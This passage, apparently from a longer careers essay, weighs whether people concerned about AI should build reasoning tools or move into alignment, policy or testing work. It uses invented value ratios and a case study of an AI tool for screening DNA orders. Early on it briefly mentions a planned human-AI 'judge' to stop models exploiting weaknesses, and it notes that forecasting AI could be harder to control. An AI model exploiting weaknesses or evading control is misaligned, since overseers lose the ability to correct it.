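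Some of that work could also suit a designer. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes Sampura Research, a non-profit that has raised $6.5 million and has another $4.2 million pledged. It plans to build a "judge" that combines people and AI to help companies stop their models from exploiting weaknesses, perhaps by calling in a person when the AI is unsure. Someone would have to design what that person sees and decide how long they have to answer.

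However, another worker isn't always more valuable on a more important problem. The companies with the worst incidents have money, engineers they can reassign and strong reasons to fix the problems. An outside recruit probably adds more in areas where companies have less reason to act, such as independent testing or laws that bind them all.

If the incidents raised the value ratio from 3 to 6, the most displacement a recruiting drive could cause and still be worthwhile fell from 42% to 21% in the table. Anyone who supported moving people into reasoning tools in 2025 should therefore be more careful now about whom they recruit.

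In defence of the tools, Forethought argued that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving situations. The summer of 2026 was one such situation, when company boards had to decide whether to stop training and governments had to decide whether to believe them. 80,000 Hours had warned that decisions that once took years might have to be made in months, and that anyone who waits for the market to supply the tools could get them too late. It also thought that having compliance-checking software a few months earlier might let rivals agree on safety commitments in time. A slowdown would need such software, because each company would want to know whether the others had really slowed down.

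The reply works best for tools like that, which help with a decision somebody is about to make. It works less well for a general fact-checker, because the factions in the argument over AI disagree about goals as well as facts, and even a perfectly accurate tool would not settle the disagreement about goals. Some people, for example, oppose a slowdown because they want the United States to stay ahead of China.

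The tools also have to arrive in time, and so do the people who switch to alignment. Suppose Rodriguez is right that 18 months remain. With the same invented figures as before, the designer could do 15 units of tool work in that time. If she first needed a year to retrain for alignment, she would have six months left and would do one unit of alignment work. She should then choose alignment only if a unit of it is worth more than 15 units of tool work, three times her usual threshold. But if officials took a year to trust her tool, only the tool's last six months would count, for 5 units, and her threshold would return to 5.

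The infrastructure engineer needs no retraining and could do 8 units of tool work or 4 units of alignment work a year. Over 18 months, he could do 12 units of tool work if people trusted the tool immediately, or 6 of alignment work. If people took a year to trust the tool, his work on it would be worth only 4 units, and he should choose alignment even if a unit of it were worth slightly less than a unit of tool work. A short deadline therefore gives him a strong reason to go into security, but gives the designer much less reason to leave the work she can already do.

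## Making the choice and checking it later

The designer and the engineer can compare their options because their figures are invented. Real builders don't know how many units they would produce in any kind of work, and they will learn more from employers and users than from thinking it over at home. A builder who is worried about AI could find out in this order:

1. Apply for posts in reasoning tools, alignment and policy before choosing among them.
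2. Ask people who hire for alignment and policy what she would add, as well as friends who build tools.
3. Write down a value ratio before any offer arrives.
4. Name the first people who would use her tool.
5. Run a short trial with them.
6. Set an adoption target, and a date on which she will stop if she misses it.

The applications come first because a builder who has no project yet has nothing to defend.

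### Applications, advice and a number

One rejection is weak evidence of poor fit. A coach quoted in *Building effective altruism*, who has advised more than 70 people trying to change careers, says that frequent rejections leave many of them dejected, and blames misleading recruitment messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer thinks she has a 20% chance of being good at policy work. If she is, one application in five will get her an interview, and if she isn't, one in twenty will. A single rejection lowers her estimate only to about 17%, and ten in a row lower it to about 4%, but one interview raises it to 50%. She should therefore send several applications of each kind and give more weight to an interview than to a rejection. An interview is useful evidence only if employers can recognise people who will do the work well. There is some reason to doubt that they can, because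 the MATS coding test hardly predicted mentors' later ratings.

Advice needs the same care. Friends who build tools presumably believe in them, and recruiters have loyalties too. For example, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues in BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* that the field badly needs amplifiers. The designer will learn more from questions with factual answers, such as how long the post has been empty, who would get it if she declined, and what a good recruit would have finished after six months.

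She should write down the value ratio before she hears back, because an offer from a tool team could easily persuade her that alignment is worth a little less than she had thought. A range is enough, and she needs a separate one for policy work. If she would switch to alignment only above 5, a range of 2 to 4 means she can stop worrying about the ratio, while a range of 2 to 8 means she needs to learn more before making a long commitment.

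### Whether a project deserves a trial

80,000 Hours recommends projects that the market neglects, that are unlikely to advance dangerous AI capabilities, and that are more useful for good purposes than for harmful ones, or at least hard to misuse. It thinks a fact-checker is much safer to build than a tool for strategic planning or persuasion. Forecasting tools also carry some risk, because an AI system that predicts events well may also plan well, which could make it harder to control. Negotiation software could give a group an unfair advantage over rivals who don't have it. 80,000 Hours suggests making such tools widely available so that no single group gets ahead, though people with bad intentions, who it guesses are uncommon, could then use them too.

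The three conditions help a builder avoid wasted or harmful projects, but a tool that nobody uses can still meet all of them. She also needs evidence that somebody wants her tool, so she should be able to name its first users.

80,000 Hours admits that choosing projects by these conditions is much harder than it sounds. It requires enterprise, ease with ambiguity and good judgement. Most people would probably say they have these traits, so the designer can look for evidence. If the travel site tested rival versions of its pages, she can check how often she correctly predicted the winner. She can also ask whether she has ever started something without being told to, or dropped an idea of her own before somebody made her. Whatever she finds, 80,000 Hours advises her to build a network in AI safety and discuss specific ideas with people there before she begins.

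### An organiser who went looking for projects

In mid-2025 Alejandro Acelas dropped several contract jobs to recruit builders for AI tools that reduce existential risk. He had earlier left a job in AI governance because he was increasingly uneasy about helping to impose permanent restrictions on a technology that people were only beginning to understand. He set out to make Forethought's 30% proposal happen or discover why it wasn't worth doing. In July he wrote that he saw few applications, if any, that he could wholeheartedly support. He concluded that the field lacked people who could work out what was needed.

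Acelas then spent a month and a half in Oxford working on the problem full-time. He reported in a grant proposal, *AI to screen DNA orders*, that he had found no promising opening he felt able to fill in the short term. He had drafted additions to a careers guide for founders, written some blog posts and given minor help to a few people already working in the area.

The proposal itself was much narrower. Some companies make DNA to order, and a few sequences could help a criminal create a dangerous pathogen. When someone orders one of these, careful companies check who they are, which can take trained staff several hours. Acelas and Hanna Pálya, a doctoral student in mathematical epidemiology, wanted to build an AI tool that would gather the evidence for a person to judge. It therefore counts as a specialised reasoning tool.

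Acelas found this idea in Langenkamp's *Five Tractable Biosecurity Projects You Could Start Tomorrow*, not while recruiting. Langenkamp described a tool that would show which organisms a scientist had worked on, and said that several biosecurity organisations wanted it. Acelas replied that he had made a crude demonstration in half an hour, and thought somebody could make a decently useful product in under 30 hours. He kept the project when he dropped most of his others.

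The proposal had a funding goal of $48,000 and raised $26,000, nearly all of it from Astral Codex Ten's grant programme. He and Pálya planned to work full-time from January 2026 and approach DNA companies directly. After three months they would decide whether to cut back, recruit more people or offer the project to a specialist biosecurity organisation. They had identified their users and set a review date, but the proposal gave no adoption target.

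*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026), published in July, compared AI models with people on 41 customer profiles. The best model made the right choice about whether to raise a concern in 90.2% of checks, against 89.0% for people. It cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's time to review its report, while people working alone cost $14.04. These results are promising, but the people were two of the paper's authors, who had no training for the task, and the author who marked the answers knew whose they were. In a small separate test with a made-up customer, eight of ten AI set-ups mistook a fake laboratory for a real company with an almost identical web address, a mistake that a tool meant to stop criminals will have to make less often.

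Adoption is still uncertain. Langenkamp's co-author Tessa Alexanian, who posts as tessa a, says that customer-service staff answer such questions by searching the web as they see fit, so there are people who could use these tools. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) reports that a free version, Cliver, was released alongside the research. But Acelas and colleagues ran their test outside any DNA company, and say only that several well-known ones were exploring such tools.

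Acelas achieved more by working on one need that specialists had described to him than by searching generally for openings. This is one person's experience, and mostly his own account of it. He had also spent six months on independent research into how AI models work internally and taken part in two AI safety fellowships, so he had some experience of all three kinds of work before he settled on a tool. Given his background, he might otherwise have gone into alignment or policy.

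### The trial and the date

Acelas says a project he thought might take 30 hours lasted about a year. Software often takes longer to build than its makers expect, so a builder should set a stopping date before starting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer's 10 units of tool work a year are an average. She has a one in four chance of making a tool worth 40 units a year, and otherwise makes one that nobody uses. If she stayed with the tool either way, she would produce 30 units on average over three years. If she could tell after six months which tool she had, and left a failure for alignment work worth 6 units a year, she would average about 41. Even if she wrongly abandoned a good tool one time in five, she would average 37. This depends on the alignment work still being available, so she should stay in touch with the people who considered hiring her.

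Weekly use without reminders is a good adoption target because people rarely keep using a product out of kindness, though they might praise it in an interview for that reason. Accuracy is harder to measure. Acelas and colleagues calculate that with 41 profiles they could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points, so a trial of that size could miss a modest improvement.

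If she misses her target, she needn't give up on reasoning tools. 80,000 Hours suggests joining a government agency that might later use them, or learning to run projects at a technology company. She could also help an institution adopt someone else's tool, which might suit a designer who understands users but has no good idea for a tool herself.

### Three people, three answers

The people and figures in these cases are invented.

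The designer writes down a value ratio between 2 and 6. She sends four applications of each kind. All the alignment employers reject her, and two tell her they have plenty of other candidates. A think tank likes her writing but says she would need two years in government first. A non-profit offers her twelve weeks of funding to build a tool for eight parliamentary researchers who brief politicians on AI. No company plans to make one for so few people, and the tool would use existing models without making them more capable.

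Even at a ratio of 6, she would add only about 1 unit in an alignment post that another candidate could fill, so she takes the non-profit's offer. Her target is for five of the researchers to use the tool every week by the end, and six do. They get 31 of 40 test questions right with the tool and 30 of 40 similar questions right without it, so she learns almost nothing about accuracy. She continues for six months and arranges a test ten times as large, which could detect a gain of about nine points. If the test shows no gain, she will stop, even if the six researchers still like the tool, and she accepts that she might be abandoning something slightly useful.

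A senior engineer has an offer from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but he would rather build a forecasting tool. In a year he could do 8 units of work on the tool or 4 on testing, and he has written down that a unit of testing is worth 4 units of tool work. The organisation tells him that if he declines, the post will probably stay empty for six months and then go to somebody who would do 3 units a year. That person would do 1.5 units in the first year, so he would add 2.5, worth 10 units of tool work. He expects general AI models to match his forecasting tool after six months, so building it would add only 4 units. He takes the testing job.

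He also plans to review the decision after a year. By then the organisation could probably replace him with the other candidate, so he would add only 1 unit a year, worth 4. If he then has an idea for a tool that no company would build, he should consider leaving.

The third person is a donor who made her money in software and has $200,000 to give. A start-up making negotiation software could turn it into 10 units of tool work. A policy group drafting rules for AI audits could turn it into 1.5 units of policy work, each of which she values at 3 units of tool work. She likes the start-up and understands its product. When she asks what would happen without her gift, the founder admits that investors would supply 70% of the money. Her gift would therefore add 3 units, if she counts nothing for what those investors would fund instead. The policy group has no other potential funder, so her gift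 there would add the equivalent of 4.5 units of tool work.

She gives the money to the policy group and offers the start-up an afternoon of advice each month. If investors had been willing to cover less than 55% of the sum, it would have been better to fund the start-up. She will decide whether to renew the gift after nine months, when the group has promised to publish a draft that auditors can criticise.

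### When fit is an excuse

The engineer and the donor both chose against their inclinations, and the designer agreed in advance on what result would make her stop. People who use fit to excuse a preference usually avoid both.

One sign is that they have never stated a value ratio. They may say that reasoning tools are important and that they are well suited to building or funding them, but those claims are too vague to dispute. Uncertainty is no excuse, because they could give a wide range. Alignment researchers who dismiss reasoning tools without giving a figure deserve the same suspicion.

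Another is that they have never tried for a different post. There can be good reasons for this, such as earlier experience of the work or a visa that limits where they can apply. But someone who says "I'd be no use in policy" should be able to explain how they know.

The most serious sign is that no result would change their answer. They would say that a tool few people use was ahead of its time, and that one many people use was a success, however often it misleads them. When Acelas was deciding whether to become a recruiter, he found it helpful to think that success might direct hundreds of people to better work, while failure would still mean six months of learning from people he found exciting. That reasoning made even failure look worthwhile because it left out what he would otherwise have done with the six months. But he did change course, which is better evidence of an open mind than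 anything he could have written beforehand.

People can also make the opposite mistake and take a prestigious job that they do badly. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* suggests that too many people who worry about global catastrophes have moved into AI alignment, partly because it has higher status and helps their careers. The writer believes biosecurity lacks entrepreneurial people who can run a large project alone. This is a suspicion from someone who wants more people in biosecurity, but the incentives are real. After thirty rejections, a builder may accept the first alignment job she is offered because it feels like proof that she belongs in the field.

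Suppose the designer interviews well and gets such a job. She does 2 units of work a year where the runner-up would have done 3. At a value ratio of 6, that loss is equivalent to 6 units of tool work a year, and she also takes up the time of a senior researcher who could have supervised someone else. Her colleagues may be too polite to tell her. She could ask herself whether she would still want the job if she could never mention it to anyone, and agree with her manager at the start on what a good recruit would have finished in six months. If she hasn't finished it by then and the runner-up is still available, she would do more for alignment by resigning.
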